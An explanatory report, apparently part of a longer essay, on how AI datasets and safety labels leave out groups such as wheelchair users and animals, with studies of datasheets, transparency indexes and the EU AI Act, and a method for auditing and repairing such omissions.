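In *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), Brazilek and Tidmarsh compared two ways of teaching compassion for animals to Llama 3.1 8B, a model already trained as an assistant. They trained one version on about 2,500 documents, such as invented institutional reports, that presented concern for animals as a normal part of good decisions, and another on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. They then tested both versions on ANIMA, in which an AI judge grades answers to 26 questions on criteria such as whether they consider the animals' interests and suggest less harmful alternatives.

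| Further training on unrelated questions and answers | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 examples | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 examples | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents worked much better than the questions and answers at first, but further training on 5,000 examples unrelated to animals removed almost all of that advantage. The comparison isn't quite fair to the questions and answers, because the model learned from 5.12 million relevant tokens in the documents and only 0.19 million in the answers. The fading still matters to anyone who plans to add an animal category to a safety dataset, because the model may lose what it learned if later training doesn't include animals.

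A related experiment used a reward model that scored only general helpfulness and quality, with no special criterion for animals. Despite this omission, training with the reward model didn't reduce compassion towards animals, while conventional training on example answers greatly reduced it. Ordinary questions may seldom force a choice between being helpful and being kind to an animal, unlike the bookings in Seville.

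The animal documents never mentioned humans, but models trained on them also scored higher on a test of compassion towards humans than models trained on documents about urban density. The difference remained after further training. An entity that has no label can therefore benefit from labels for others.

Brazilek is the first author of these four 2026 papers, and her organisation, Compassion Aligned Machine Learning, works to make AI more compassionate towards animals. The two action benchmarks use a program to score choices, which leaves little room for the researchers' judgement, but ANIMA depends on an AI judge that nobody has yet checked against human experts. Replications by other groups would make the evidence much stronger.

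### An experiment that would separate labels from ordinary text

None of these studies trains the same model with and without animals in its safety labels. Researchers could test the effect of leaving animals out by training four versions of a small model from scratch.

| | Safety raters count harm to animals | Safety raters consider only people and property |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training text | Version A | Version B |
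| The same text without discussion of animal welfare | Version C | Version D |

Safety training should use the same questions and answers for all four versions, including some about animals, so that only the raters' instructions differ. Otherwise version A's training would also include more text about animals than version B's, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the instructions or the extra text had made the difference. They would need to train each version several times, because results vary by chance, and test it before and after safety training.

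The tests should include written answers as well as choices like those on the simulated farm, with dogs, pigs and hay bales in the tractor's path. If an omission leaves ordinary human attitudes in place, version B should behave much as it did before safety training and spare dogs more often than pigs. If an omission produces indifference, version B should treat all animals worse as safety training proceeds, until it treats dogs and pigs no differently from hay bales. Comparing A with B would show the effect of the labels, and comparing B with D would show the effect of the text.

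The result may well depend on how much extra time or fuel it takes to spare an animal. The researchers should therefore include some detours that take no extra time or fuel and some that use a lot of fuel. Version B might spare animals when doing so doesn't slow the harvest, because of its training text, but run them over when it does, because its raters rewarded only the harvest. Both explanations would then be partly right, and a company would need labels mainly for situations in which animals' interests conflict with the user's.

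### Should safety labels include animals?

Hagendorff and colleagues argue that AI fairness work should cover animals. One of them is Peter Singer, the philosopher best known for arguing against speciesism. They reason that animals who can feel pain have an interest in avoiding it, and that similar interests deserve equal consideration, whoever has them. Pigs and dogs have similar capacities and interests, so it is arbitrary to treat an injury to a dog as cruelty and the same injury to a pig as normal business. An AI system that learns this distinction from people's past behaviour will repeat it to millions of users and make it harder to change.

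The argument depends most on the claim about equal consideration. Someone can reject that claim, give human interests far more weight, and still think an animal's pain matters. Hagendorff and colleagues don't argue that every distinction between species is wrong, and most of their examples compare farmed animals with pets rather than animals with humans.

They also concede the main objection, which is that a speciesist model accurately reflects what most people think and do. Nearly every country has endorsed human rights in some form, but there is no such consensus about animals. They answer that fairness work aims at the world as it should be. Engineers don't excuse racism in a model on the grounds that it accurately reflects the training data, so they shouldn't excuse speciesism on those grounds either.

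Critics can reply that an AI company has no mandate to decide how the world should be. OpenAI warns that training its models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The same worry applies to labels. If raters marked every recipe with bacon as harmful, a chatbot trained on those labels would press a minority's view on everyone who asked for breakfast ideas. Even Anthropic, which names animal welfare in its constitution, asks Claude not to lecture people who haven't asked for ethical guidance.

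This is a good reason to keep contested judgements out of the labels, but it doesn't justify leaving out animals. Hagendorff and colleagues point out that most people agree cruelty to animals is bad. A company that wants its labels to follow prevailing opinion should therefore include it, and the dog bait would be an easy case. People do disagree about farming, hunting and experiments on animals. For these, raters could record whether an answer is honest about what happens to the animals, which they can judge without agreeing on whether the practice is wrong.

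Species probably doesn't belong on the list of protected attributes for hate speech. Insulting pigs as a group doesn't harm them, but giving someone practical help with hurting them does, so animals fit better in a harm taxonomy. Including them there would give them some protection without requiring raters to treat speciesism as equivalent to racism.

Following prevailing opinion also requires deciding whose opinion counts. Eating dogs or horses is acceptable in some societies and repugnant in others, and American children favour humans over animals much less than American adults do. The models that Jotautaitė and colleagues tested didn't match the adults. They were more likely than adults to let 100 dogs drown to save one person, and less likely to choose a human over an equally able chimpanzee. A company that wanted its model to reflect the public's view of animals would have to include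 animals in its labels and tests, if only to measure how far the model was from that view.

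## Do datasheets reveal whom a dataset leaves out?

A team can fill in the standard datasheet truthfully without revealing whom its dataset leaves out. A datasheet is a document in which the team answers set questions about how the dataset was made and what it contains. Some of these questions would lead the team to report an omission it had already noticed, but none is directly about people or animals without a usable label.

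In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) took the idea of a datasheet from the electronics industry, where each component comes with a sheet of test results and recommended uses. They wanted to help users judge whether a dataset suits their task, and to make dataset creators think about their choices. They therefore advise teams not to automate the answers, and to read all the datasheet's questions before collecting any data, while they can still change their plans.

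The questions fall into seven sections: motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing (including cleaning and labelling), uses, distribution and maintenance. Gebru and colleagues tested them with product teams at two large American technology companies. The teams tended to avoid legal and ethical questions when these were grouped in one section, so the researchers spread them across the other sections. They also reworded questions to discourage yes-or-no answers.

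### The questions applied to nuScenes

nuScenes is a useful test case because its annotators labelled wheelchair users, whom the benchmark's class mapping then dropped. The table gives truthful answers to eight of the questions. The three without quotation marks are shortened.

| Datasheet question | A truthful answer for nuScenes | Does it reveal that wheelchair users aren't scored? |
| --- | --- | --- |
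| "What do the instances that comprise the dataset represent?" | Street scenes in Boston and Singapore, with boxes in 23 categories | No |
| "Is there a label or target associated with each instance?" | Each box has one of the 23 categories | Only if the team adds the ten benchmark classes |
| "Is any information missing from individual instances?" | Faces and number plates are blurred | No |
| "Does the dataset identify any subpopulations?" | Yes, including children and wheelchair users, who have 503 boxes | No |
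| Was there any preprocessing, cleaning or labelling? | For the benchmark, the team merged similar classes and removed those with fewer than 10,000 annotations | Only if the team names the removed classes |
| Is the software for this available? | Yes | Only to someone who reads the class mapping in the code |
| Could anything about the dataset affect future uses? | Benchmark scores don't cover wheelchair users | Yes |
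| "Are there tasks for which the dataset should not be used?" | Using the benchmark score to show that a car detects wheelchair users | Yes |

The datasheet question about missing information looks the most likely to reveal who was left out, but its guidance excludes "intentionally removed information". The nuScenes team intentionally removed wheelchairs from the benchmark, so its answer to this question could omit them.

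The answer about subpopulations is accurate but misleading, because someone who reads that nuScenes has 503 wheelchair boxes will probably assume that detectors trained on the benchmark learn from them.

A datasheet can omit the problem partly because it describes the dataset, which still contains the wheelchair boxes. The class mapping belongs to the benchmark that the team built on top of the dataset, so a team that interprets the questions narrowly can answer all of them without mentioning the mapping. The last two answers in the table describe the problem plainly, but a team would write them only if it had already thought about wheelchair users.

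Adding one question to datasheets would fill this gap: "Which annotated categories do the official training or test classes leave out, how many examples does each have, and why?" For nuScenes, the answer would list nine categories, including wheelchairs, strollers and animals. Gebru and colleagues expect others to adapt their questions, and *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) already proposes adding a few questions about security.

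The extra question wouldn't help with an ontology-level omission. The e-scooter dataset *MicroVision* never had a category for dogs, so its team would have nothing to list. Even a complete datasheet wouldn't mention dogs, so a reader would notice the omission only if they already had dogs in mind, and then the five class names would be enough to show it.

### The published record for nuScenes

Data cards, which Google Research developed, are a more compact alternative to datasheets that replaces most of the open questions with short fields and tick boxes. Researchers at RWTH Aachen University, not the dataset's makers, produced the public card for nuScenes, *NuScenes Dataset*. *Towards Trustworthy and Explainable AI for Perception Models* (Beemelmanns, Sharifi and colleagues, 2026) describes the Aachen test vehicle, whose dashboard can display such cards alongside the detector's output.

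The nuScenes card contradicts itself about the people in the dataset. It has box counts for all 23 categories, including wheelchairs, but in a later field the researchers wrote that disabled adults are "not explicitly categorized". They also marked age as "not annotated", although the card has separate counts for adults and children. They ticked "non-disabled elderly" as a represented group, but nobody can check this from the labels because the dataset has no category for old people. The card also doesn't list the ten classes scored in the benchmark.

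The template may have contributed to these mistakes. It has one field for classes and another, several pages later, for groups of people, and nothing prompts the writer to compare them.

Outsiders also lack information. *MT-Adapted Datasheets for Datasets* (2020), a version for machine translation data, drops every question about preprocessing and labelling because experts who hadn't made the dataset most likely couldn't answer them. Those questions are the most likely to reveal a class mapping. For nuScenes, an outsider could have found the answer in the 2020 supplement or the code, but that takes more work than filling in a form.

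The retrospective by Fong and colleagues adds details that only the dataset's makers could know. Scale AI, the annotation contractor, used "multiple rounds of undocumented quality assurance". Fong and colleagues explain that annotation companies typically don't reveal how they check their work, so the makers of nuScenes can't fully document the quality of their own labels.

The nuScenes team also reviewed the class and size of every tracked object, then the position and orientation of each box. They rendered videos of each scene with the boxes drawn in, which exposed several missing annotations, and looked individually at objects of unusual size. These checks could reveal a wheelchair user whom an annotator had missed, but not the later decision to leave wheelchairs out of the benchmark, because the team was checking annotations against the original 23 categories.

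Fong and colleagues praise the "broad class taxonomy" of nuScenes for letting users concentrate on rare classes. The annotations do allow this, but the main detection benchmark has no wheelchair class. They also mention that the benchmark for classifying individual lidar points reduces up to 32 classes to 16, but they don't list there which ones disappear. To learn what happened to wheelchair users, a reader has to combine the card's box counts with the supplement's 10,000-annotation rule, or read the code.

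### Documentation that programs can read

Croissant is a format for describing datasets so that software can search and load them. Its responsible AI extension has fields for the annotation process, preprocessing, missing data, known biases and limitations. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, required Croissant descriptions for its dataset papers in 2025, according to *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (Winata, Anugraha and colleagues, 2025).

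Most of the responsible-AI fields hold free text. A program can detect that the field for biases is empty, but it can't easily tell whether an answer is true or whom it leaves out. Two structured lists would be more useful, one of the categories that annotators used and one of the classes that count towards the score. If the class mapping linked the two lists, a program could print the nine void categories of nuScenes even if nobody suspected that they existed.

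### Empty sections

Many datasets have no documentation. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) examined all 24,065 datasets on Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models and data, as of March 2023. Only 30.9% had a dataset card with any content, but those datasets accounted for 95% of downloads.

More popular datasets also had more complete cards. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets with cards, 86.0% had something in all five recommended sections, compared with 7.9% of those that nobody had downloaded. But even in the top 100, the section on social impact, biases and limitations made up just 2.1% of the text.

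*The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) found larger gaps in a sample of 321 dataset cards.

| Section of the card | Cards with full or partial content |
| --- | --- |
| Description | 68% |
| Structure | 67% |
| Additional information | 46% |
| Creation, including how people annotated the data | 17% |
| Considerations, including biases and limitations | 9% |

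The two emptiest sections are also where a team would be most likely to explain whom it left out. These figures are from 2023 or earlier, but newer model documentation has a similar weakness. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) checked 100 model cards and found that more than 90% covered the model's architecture, while only about 60% covered uses the model is unsuitable for.

Studies like these mostly measure whether a section has content. Yang and colleagues used a program that looked for section titles and checked for text beneath them. The nuScenes card would do well on such a test despite its contradictions.

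Winata and colleagues tried to go further with DataRubrics, a scheme for rating dataset papers on ten aspects of quality, including annotation guidelines and quality checks. They used a language model to rate up to 100 papers a year from each of several conferences. CVPR, the computer vision conference where nuScenes and Cityscapes appeared, consistently had the lowest share of papers with guidelines and quality checks. It was also one of several major conferences that didn't ask authors for a datasheet or checklist.

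Ratings of this kind are hard to get right. When the researchers re-examined 100 human ratings that had passed a second expert's review, 26% were still wrong. None of the ten aspects covers whom the class list leaves out. A dataset with five classes could score highly for clear guidelines and careful checking even if it had no class for dogs or wheelchair users.

### What AI companies disclose

For language models, the closest equivalent to a driving dataset's class list is the instructions that raters follow. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, with one point for each kind of information a company disclosed. The average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024.

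Companies did worst on the 34 indicators about what goes into a model, mainly data and computing power, averaging 9.2 points. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI scored at most 3 points each, and Midjourney and Mistral scored none. One of the 34 indicators covers the instructions that companies give to the people who produce their training data. IBM earned all 34 points, so a company can evidently meet this standard. But the researchers sometimes award a point to a company that explains why a contract prevents disclosure, so a company that earned this point may not have published its instructions.

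A separate indicator covers the risks a company considered when developing its model. The company earns the same point whether or not its list of risks includes animals. Publishing the list is still useful because it lets readers see what is missing.

The average fell partly because the test was harder, since 55 of the indicators were new in 2025 and only 9 stayed the same. Companies also cooperated less. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary, 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before.

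### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act comes closer than a datasheet to requiring a search for omissions. Article 10 requires providers of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to have suitable practices for design choices, annotation and labelling, and stating what they assume their data represents. Providers must also look for biases likely to affect people's health and safety, and identify gaps in the data that would prevent compliance with the Act. Their technical documentation must cover labelling procedures, and the Act mentions datasheets as a way to provide such information.

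These duties don't apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Even then, Article 10 won't apply directly to self-driving cars. Road vehicles fall under the EU's separate approval rules, and the Act requires the European Commission to take requirements like Article 10 into account when it writes new vehicle approval rules. Carmakers can still document their systems voluntarily. AITHENA's *Data and Model Cards*, from a project on AI in automated vehicles, includes a model card template that it describes as compatible with the Act's technical documentation.

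If similar rules covered a pedestrian detector, they could well expose the nuScenes mapping. A provider looking for biases that affect safety would have good reason to ask why wheelchair users are mapped to void. The rules would help less with people nobody had thought to create a category for, because a provider can't describe a gap it hasn't noticed. The bias check is about people, so it wouldn't protect a dog. Providers give the technical documentation to the authorities but don't have to publish it, so outside researchers might never see it.

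Companies that make general-purpose models already have a separate duty, to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The Commission's template for this summary covers sources such as public datasets, licensed material, crawled websites, user data and synthetic data. A company can complete it without disclosing how its raters define harm, including whether they could mark down advice on poisoning a dog.

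### Does documentation change practice?

A team can fully document whom its dataset leaves out without correcting the omission. Winata and colleagues argue that datasheets describe a dataset without measuring its quality, and that dataset users seldom consult the datasheets. They warn that conference requirements could become "mere procedural formalities", because authors give vague answers and reviewers lack the time or guidance to assess them.

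Their comparison of accepted and rejected NeurIPS papers also suggests this, although they interpret it differently. Similar shares of both groups described their annotation guidelines. Winata and colleagues take this as a sign that authors follow the conference's policy even in papers that reviewers reject. But the shares would also be similar if reviewers ignored annotation guidelines when choosing papers.

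Teams also have reasons not to disclose whom a dataset leaves out. Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that datasheets take time and can expose an organisation to legal risk. A company that sells a pedestrian detector might hesitate to write that its test scores don't cover wheelchair users, since a lawyer could quote that sentence after a crash.

The best evidence that outside pressure works concerns disclosure. Between the 2023 and 2024 editions of the transparency index, the average score rose from 37 to 58, and companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Some set up internal procedures for preparing their reports. The gains didn't always last. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power and energy used for its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Wan and colleagues didn't measure whether any company changed its data or its instructions to raters as a result.

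Gebru and colleagues report that Microsoft, Google and IBM tried out datasheets internally, but they don't report whether any team chose different categories as a result. An experiment could test this by having some teams fill in a datasheet before choosing their categories and others afterwards, then comparing the categories they chose.

Publishing the original labels has had a clearer effect. Datasheets include a question about whether the team saved its raw data for "unanticipated future uses", and the nuScenes team did something similar by releasing annotations in all 23 categories. Peri and colleagues used these annotations to restore some of the dropped classes, although not wheelchairs.

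## How can a team find and repair omissions in its labels?

Outsiders can restore a dropped class if the original labels are public, but the team that builds a system can look for omissions before it is used on the road. In a five-step audit, the team lists everyone the system could affect, follows each category through the code, estimates how many individuals the annotators missed, tests the finished system, and chooses a repair. The list comes first because nobody can search code or images for someone they haven't thought of.

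### List who could be affected

The list of entities has to come from outside the dataset, because the team can't find missing categories by looking only at the existing ones. For a car, useful sources include injury statistics, disability organisations, animal welfare groups and industry standards. The team then marks each entity as having its own class or as merged, void, absent from the schema or unannotated.

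No single source is complete. ASAM's OpenLABEL format is an obvious place to start. GAIA-X 4 PLC-AAD's public listing, *openlabel Classes*, has 243 classes, most of them for roads, weather and manoeuvres. The table compares its road-user classes with those in nuScenes.

| Road user | In the OpenLABEL listing | In the nuScenes benchmark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wheelchair user | Yes | Void |
| Animal | Yes, one class for all species | Void |
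| Person riding an animal | Yes | Absent |
| Child | No | Merged into "pedestrian" |
| Stroller | No | Void |
| Scooter user | No | Void |
| Person with a cane | No | Merged, because annotators have no category for canes |

A team that started only from OpenLABEL could forget strollers, and one that started only from nuScenes could forget people on horseback. A team can undo the merging of children by changing the class mapping, but it would have to go through the images again to separate cane users.

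Injury statistics help a team decide which groups to check first. For example, wheelchair users have a higher reported death rate in car accidents, which is a reason to check them early. But crash reports often omit wheelchair use and animals.

Talking to people who know the setting can fill some of these gaps. *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown* (Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk, 2025) reviewed 73 studies of fairness in medical AI and found that 90% used legally protected characteristics to define groups. Only 14% used clinical factors, and 5% used features of the health system. In three case studies at Stanford Health Care, discussions with stakeholders identified vulnerable groups specific to each case, although their main purpose was to bring out conflicts of values. A wheelchair users' group might similarly tell a car company that some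 users push themselves backwards with their feet. Software that expects people to travel in the direction they face would predict their path wrongly.

For a language model, the team can start with the law. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (Simson, Fabris and Kern, 2024) compared eight legal sources, including African, Arab and Southeast Asian human rights documents. Several sources prohibit discrimination based on language, birth, property or social origin, categories that engineers' lists often omit. None of the sources protects animals, so the team has to add them from another source.

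### Follow each category through the code

Next, the team checks what its own programs do to each category. It can keep the annotators' original category attached to every box and count how many boxes of each category remain after every mapping and filter. It should also run a small test scene with one box from each category and check the training target the program produces at each box's location. This test needs no new labels. With the MMDetection3D recipe for nuScenes, it would show that the program drops the wheelchair user's box and treats that location as "background".

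Even researchers who study fairness drop small groups at this stage. Simson and colleagues examined 280 uses of datasets in 142 publications on fair machine learning. The dataset they followed most closely was COMPAS, which contains records of people in Florida whom courts had assessed with software that predicts reoffending. It sorts people into six racial categories. Of 69 publications that used it, 59 gave enough detail to reconstruct what had happened to those categories:

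- 38 deleted the people in some of the smaller groups.
- 20 kept everyone but merged the smaller groups.
- One kept all six categories.

In 53 of the 59 studies, only two groups remained. Asian and Native American people were still separate groups only in the study that kept all six categories.

The likely reason is that results for a small group are unstable, which is also the reason the nuScenes designers gave for dropping rare classes. Simson and colleagues accept that this problem has no easy solution. They recommend keeping the groups and reporting how uncertain each result is, so that readers can see the groups and how weak the evidence about them is.

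How a team groups people can also decide which model looks fairest. Nine of the publications used records of a Portuguese bank's telephone marketing, with seven combinations of dataset version, protected attribute and grouping among them. Simson and colleagues trained 13 models under each combination and ranked them by predictive performance and by fairness. The performance rankings were similar across combinations, with a mean correlation of 0.75, but the fairness rankings had a mean correlation of only 0.04. A team should therefore settle on its groups before it sees any results, or it may pick the grouping that makes its preferred model look fairest.

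Most of these publications date from 2021 or earlier, though a smaller check of work from 2023 found similar habits. These publications use tables of records, not images, and come from research, so they don't show how often companies drop groups. Outsiders would struggle to find out, since even among these publications only 39% of the dataset uses came with source code. The team has the code and can sensibly publish the counts in a datasheet.

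### Estimate how many individuals the annotators missed

A trace through the code covers only the boxes that annotators drew. To estimate how many boxes are missing, a team can have a second group label a sample of the same images without seeing the first group's boxes.

Suppose the first pass finds 40 pedestrians, the second finds 50, and 25 of them are the same people. The first pass therefore found 25 of the second pass's 50, or half. If it found half of everyone, then 40 is half the total, and there are 80 pedestrians in the images. In general, with a and b finds and m in common, the estimate is

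N = ab / m.

The two passes found 65 different people between them (40 + 50 − 25), so both missed about 15.

Biologists have long used this method to count fish and birds. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, recommend it for any search by two people, such as a search for medical papers, and show how uncertain the answer is. Their formula for the average number that both searches missed is

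(a − m + 1)(b − m + 1) / (m − 2),

which gives 18 here instead of 15, with a standard deviation of about 8. (They derive it for searches that stop after a set number of finds, but it is close for complete searches when the numbers are large.) The total is then about 83. Allowing two standard deviations either way, the first pass covered somewhere between 40% and 60% of the pedestrians. A sample this small can show that annotation coverage is poor, but it can't show whether a new guideline has raised it from 50% to 55%.

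False finds make the estimated total too high. If 10 of the second pass's 50 finds were posters and reflections, only 40 were real, and the estimate falls from 80 to 40 × 40 / 25 = 64. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) applies the method to references inside a computer-checked proof and gives a general rule. When one list is complete and correct, the estimate is too high by a factor of one divided by the other list's precision. Someone should therefore check that the finds are real before calculating the estimate.

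Shared blind spots have the opposite effect and are harder to notice. The formula assumes that everyone is equally easy to find. In the next example, each pass finds 80% of people in the open but only 20% of those who are half hidden.

| | Actually present | First pass | Second pass | In common | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In the open | 50 | 40 | 40 | 32 | 50 |
| Half hidden | 50 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 50 |
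| Everyone together | 100 | 50 | 50 | 34 | 74 |

The combined estimate is 74 people, but 100 are present. The first pass therefore seems to have covered 68% of them, when it covered only half. Both passes found mostly the people who were easy to find, so their results overlapped more than those of two independent searches would have.

Estimating people in the open and half-hidden people separately removes the error in this example, and a real team could similarly group people by size, distance and visibility. The team would need a much larger sample, because an estimate based on two people in common is nearly worthless, and Webster and Kemp's formula doesn't work with fewer than three.

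Splitting the sample can't correct for a kind of road user that both passes always miss. If the images also contain 40 dogs, and neither group of annotators has a category for dogs, the counts are still 40, 50 and 25. The estimate stays at 80 road users when there are 120, so the first pass seems to have found half of them when it found only a third. The second group should therefore work from the list in the first step, with an extra category for anything alive that doesn't fit. Letting them watch video also helps, because a half-hidden child is often easier to notice when moving.

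### Can an open-vocabulary detector do the second pass?

Labelling everything twice is expensive. An open-vocabulary detector, which searches images for whatever a user describes in words, could do the second pass more cheaply. The team can use the words on its list as search terms.

The most relevant test used SAM3, a model from Meta that outlines every example of a named thing in an image. Deniz and Koçyiğit (2026), in *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation*, ran it on the nuScenes validation images without training it on nuScenes. SAM3 found and correctly labeled 84% of the annotated objects within scoring range, and 77% of the pedestrians. It outlined another 2% of pedestrians but gave them the wrong label. Searching all 150 scenes for 13 words took about an hour on one graphics processor. Adding words increases the time, but a list of 30 or 40 road users would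 still be practical.

The objects the detector misses are a bigger concern. The researchers combined SAM3's outlines with lidar to place 3D boxes and counted how many annotated objects had one of these boxes within 4 metres.

| How much of the object is visible | Under 15 m away | 15 to 30 m | Over 30 m |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% to 100% | 96% | 87% | 68% |
| Under 40% | 80% | 59% | 33% |

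Human annotators also tend to miss distant and half-hidden people, so using this system as the second pass would produce the error in the earlier example and make the coverage estimate too high.

The 77% measures SAM3 against the nuScenes annotators' boxes, so it doesn't measure how many pedestrians the annotators missed. To measure that, someone would have to look at SAM3's extra detections and count the real people among them.

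An audit should also try several search words, because the choice of word affects what it finds. Deniz and Koçyiğit first searched for "person" and got people on billboards as well as people on the street, so they switched to "pedestrian". That word could work less well for someone in a wheelchair. The researchers scored only the ten benchmark classes, and suggest testing "child" and "stroller" in future. The original nuScenes annotations include children, strollers and wheelchairs, so a team could run at least a small version of that test now.

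There is better evidence that these detectors can reveal missing categories. Yen (2026), in *Attribution Gaps in Zero-Training LLM+OVOD Pipelines*, used a language model to name the objects in 5,000 photographs from COCO, which has labels for 80 classes, and an open-vocabulary detector to look for them. Of 27,273 detections, 12,139 didn't match any COCO box well enough, and a normal test would count them as errors. People who checked samples of these judged between two thirds and just over three quarters to be real objects without a label. The share is uncertain, and the lower limit for the stricter of two annotators was 56%.

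Few of these objects should have been boxed by COCO's annotators. Yen compared the detections with a corrected version of COCO that adds 7,217 missing objects from the same 80 classes, but the corrected version accounted for only 6% of the failures. Most of the rest were things outside the class list, such as helmets, gloves and rubbish bins, so relabelling with the same classes would not have found them.

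The same system found only 39% of the objects that COCO does label, partly because it searches only for what the language model names. It is useful for suggesting categories but unsuitable for counting missing individuals.

A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, can help check the suggestions. In *AutoVDC* (2025), Vasa, Ramadwar and colleagues at Mercedes-Benz tested this by deleting, moving and mislabelling some of the boxes in two driving datasets. An ordinary detector first flagged places where it disagreed with the labels, and a vision-language model then classified each one as an error or not. Of the deleted boxes that the detector flagged, the models detected between 41% (ViP-LLaVA) and 99% (DeepSeek-VL2), with GPT-4.1 at 80%. All of these models are now old. On nuImages, a version of Llama trained for the task found 77% of all planted errors, and 78% of the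 errors it reported were real.

These results are less encouraging for an audit of omissions, for two reasons. The researchers planted their errors at random, and the 39 real mistakes the system found in KITTI's original labels were mainly boxes around objects that nobody could see, not people without boxes. More importantly, the first stage relies on a detector trained on the dataset. Vasa and colleagues acknowledge that the detector may learn a consistent error in the labels and never flag it. For example, if the labels always leave out dogs, the detector may learn to treat dogs as background and fail to flag the omission.

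An open-vocabulary detector that has never trained on the dataset avoids that problem. The most promising approach is therefore to have it search for everything on the list, have a vision-language model sort the results, and have people decide the doubtful cases. People should also label a random sample from scratch, including images in which the software found nothing.

### Test what the finished system does

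Good labels don't guarantee good behaviour, so the team also has to test the detector on the groups from its list. A child should count as detected whatever class the detector assigns, as long as the detection isn't of somebody standing beside the child.

A detector that finds all 300 wheelchair users in a test may still have a true miss rate above zero. If the rate were p, the chance of no misses in 300 independent trials would be (1 − p)^300. This falls to 5% when p is 0.0099, so the team can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 1%. With no misses in 59 trials, the team could only rule out a rate above 5%.

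Independent trials are hard to get. One person can appear in 40 frames of a nuScenes scene, so 300 frames might show only eight people, and a detector that finds one of them in the first frame will probably find them in the next. With eight trials, the upper limit is 31%. A team should therefore count people, not frames, and decide in advance what counts as missing someone, such as failing to detect them while the car can still stop. Testing a hundred volunteers who take turns in three wheelchairs doesn't provide a hundred independent trials either, because the detector may fail on a fourth wheelchair.

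The team can test a reward model by asking the same question several times and changing only who is affected. In this example, the question is how to keep an animal out of the garden, and one answer suggests a fence while the other suggests poisoned bait. The scores in this table are invented to illustrate the method.

| Animal in the question | Score for the fence | Score for the bait | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
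| The neighbour's dog | 3.1 | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| The neighbour's brown dog | 3.0 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| A stray dog | 2.6 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| A pigeon | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.3 |

The team should compare the gaps rather than the separate scores, because a reward model's training never compares scores for different questions. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−d)) converts each gap d into the probability that the model prefers the fence, which is 90% for the neighbour's dog, 80% for the stray and 57% for the pigeon.

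The brown dog row shows how much the scores move when the change is irrelevant. The stray row shows whether the model is protecting an animal or somebody's property, and in this example it does some of both. The pigeon row shows how much of that protection extends to another species.

One question is weak evidence, because a word can affect a score for reasons unrelated to welfare. The team should repeat the test with, say, 50 questions about different situations. If species made no difference, the stray dog would have the larger gap in about 25 of them. It would have the larger gap in 40 or more by chance in far less than one in a thousand such sets of 50 questions.

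Some substitutions also change the facts. A rat in the kitchen is a health risk in a way that a dog isn't, so a model that treats the two differently isn't necessarily wrong. Before running the test, the team should write down which differences it would accept. To test a chatbot, the team can make the same substitutions and compare what the chatbot advises or does over many attempts, much as Yoldas and colleagues did with driving models.

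### Choose a repair

Most omissions have more than one possible repair.

| Repair | Main advantage | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Merge the group into "person" | Uses the boxes that already exist and learns from the many other people | The overall score can hide failures for the group |
| Give it a new class | The group gets its own score, and the car can respond to it differently | Needs many examples |
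| Add a class for any obstacle | Covers things that nobody listed | Reveals little about how the thing will move |
| Make synthetic examples | Supplies rare examples without recording anyone | May not resemble real people closely enough |
| Change the annotation guideline | Reaches individuals whose category already exists | Annotators have to go through the old images again |

For the wheelchair users in nuScenes, the best first step is to merge them into the pedestrian class. They already have boxes, the change to the class mapping is tiny, and a car mainly needs to detect that a person is there. The team can keep "wheelchair" as a second label for testing, which avoids the main weakness of merging. A separate training class makes sense later if the car needs to account for how differently wheelchairs move. Results on rare driving classes suggest that adding such a class without changing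 the training in other ways would work badly.

A dog fits less well into "person". An "animal" class would let the car anticipate sudden movements, but deer, dogs and cats look so different that the class would need many examples. Until the team has them, it can reasonably use a class for any obstacle, but annotators have to apply it consistently or the objects they skip will become background. In the meantime, the team can mask void regions.

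If annotators skipped people the schema already has a category for, the team can start by revising the guideline, ideally adding pictures of the people the annotators missed. Similarly, for a reward model, the team can add the missing harm to the raters' instructions and have them judge the affected answers again.

One strong result supports the use of synthetic data. In *WheelPose*, Huang, Pei and colleagues (2024) used a game engine to generate 70,000 images, many with several computer-made wheelchair users. They made the figures by taking recorded or AI-generated human movements and fixing the legs to a wheelchair. They then trained an existing person detector further on these images and tested it on 2,464 real images of wheelchair users from 84 YouTube videos.

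| Measure | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AP, averaged over strict and loose overlap rules | 35.2 | 69.5 |
| AP at 50% overlap | 71.5 | 90.8 |
| AP for medium-sized figures | 3.2 | 59.8 |
| AP for small figures | 0.0 | 3.2 |

Further training on synthetic people without wheelchairs lowered the average score to 31.0, so the improvement came from the wheelchairs rather than the extra training. This comparison is the closest available to a direct test of whether examples of an omitted group help a model detect that group.

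The first two rows suggest that the original detector already found many of the wheelchair users but drew poorly fitting boxes around them. The improvement at 50% overlap is more relevant for a car that has to stop. The last row is the most worrying for driving, because the repair barely helped with people who look small, as distant people do. The videos also include a lot of sport and dancing, which aren't typical of a pedestrian crossing.

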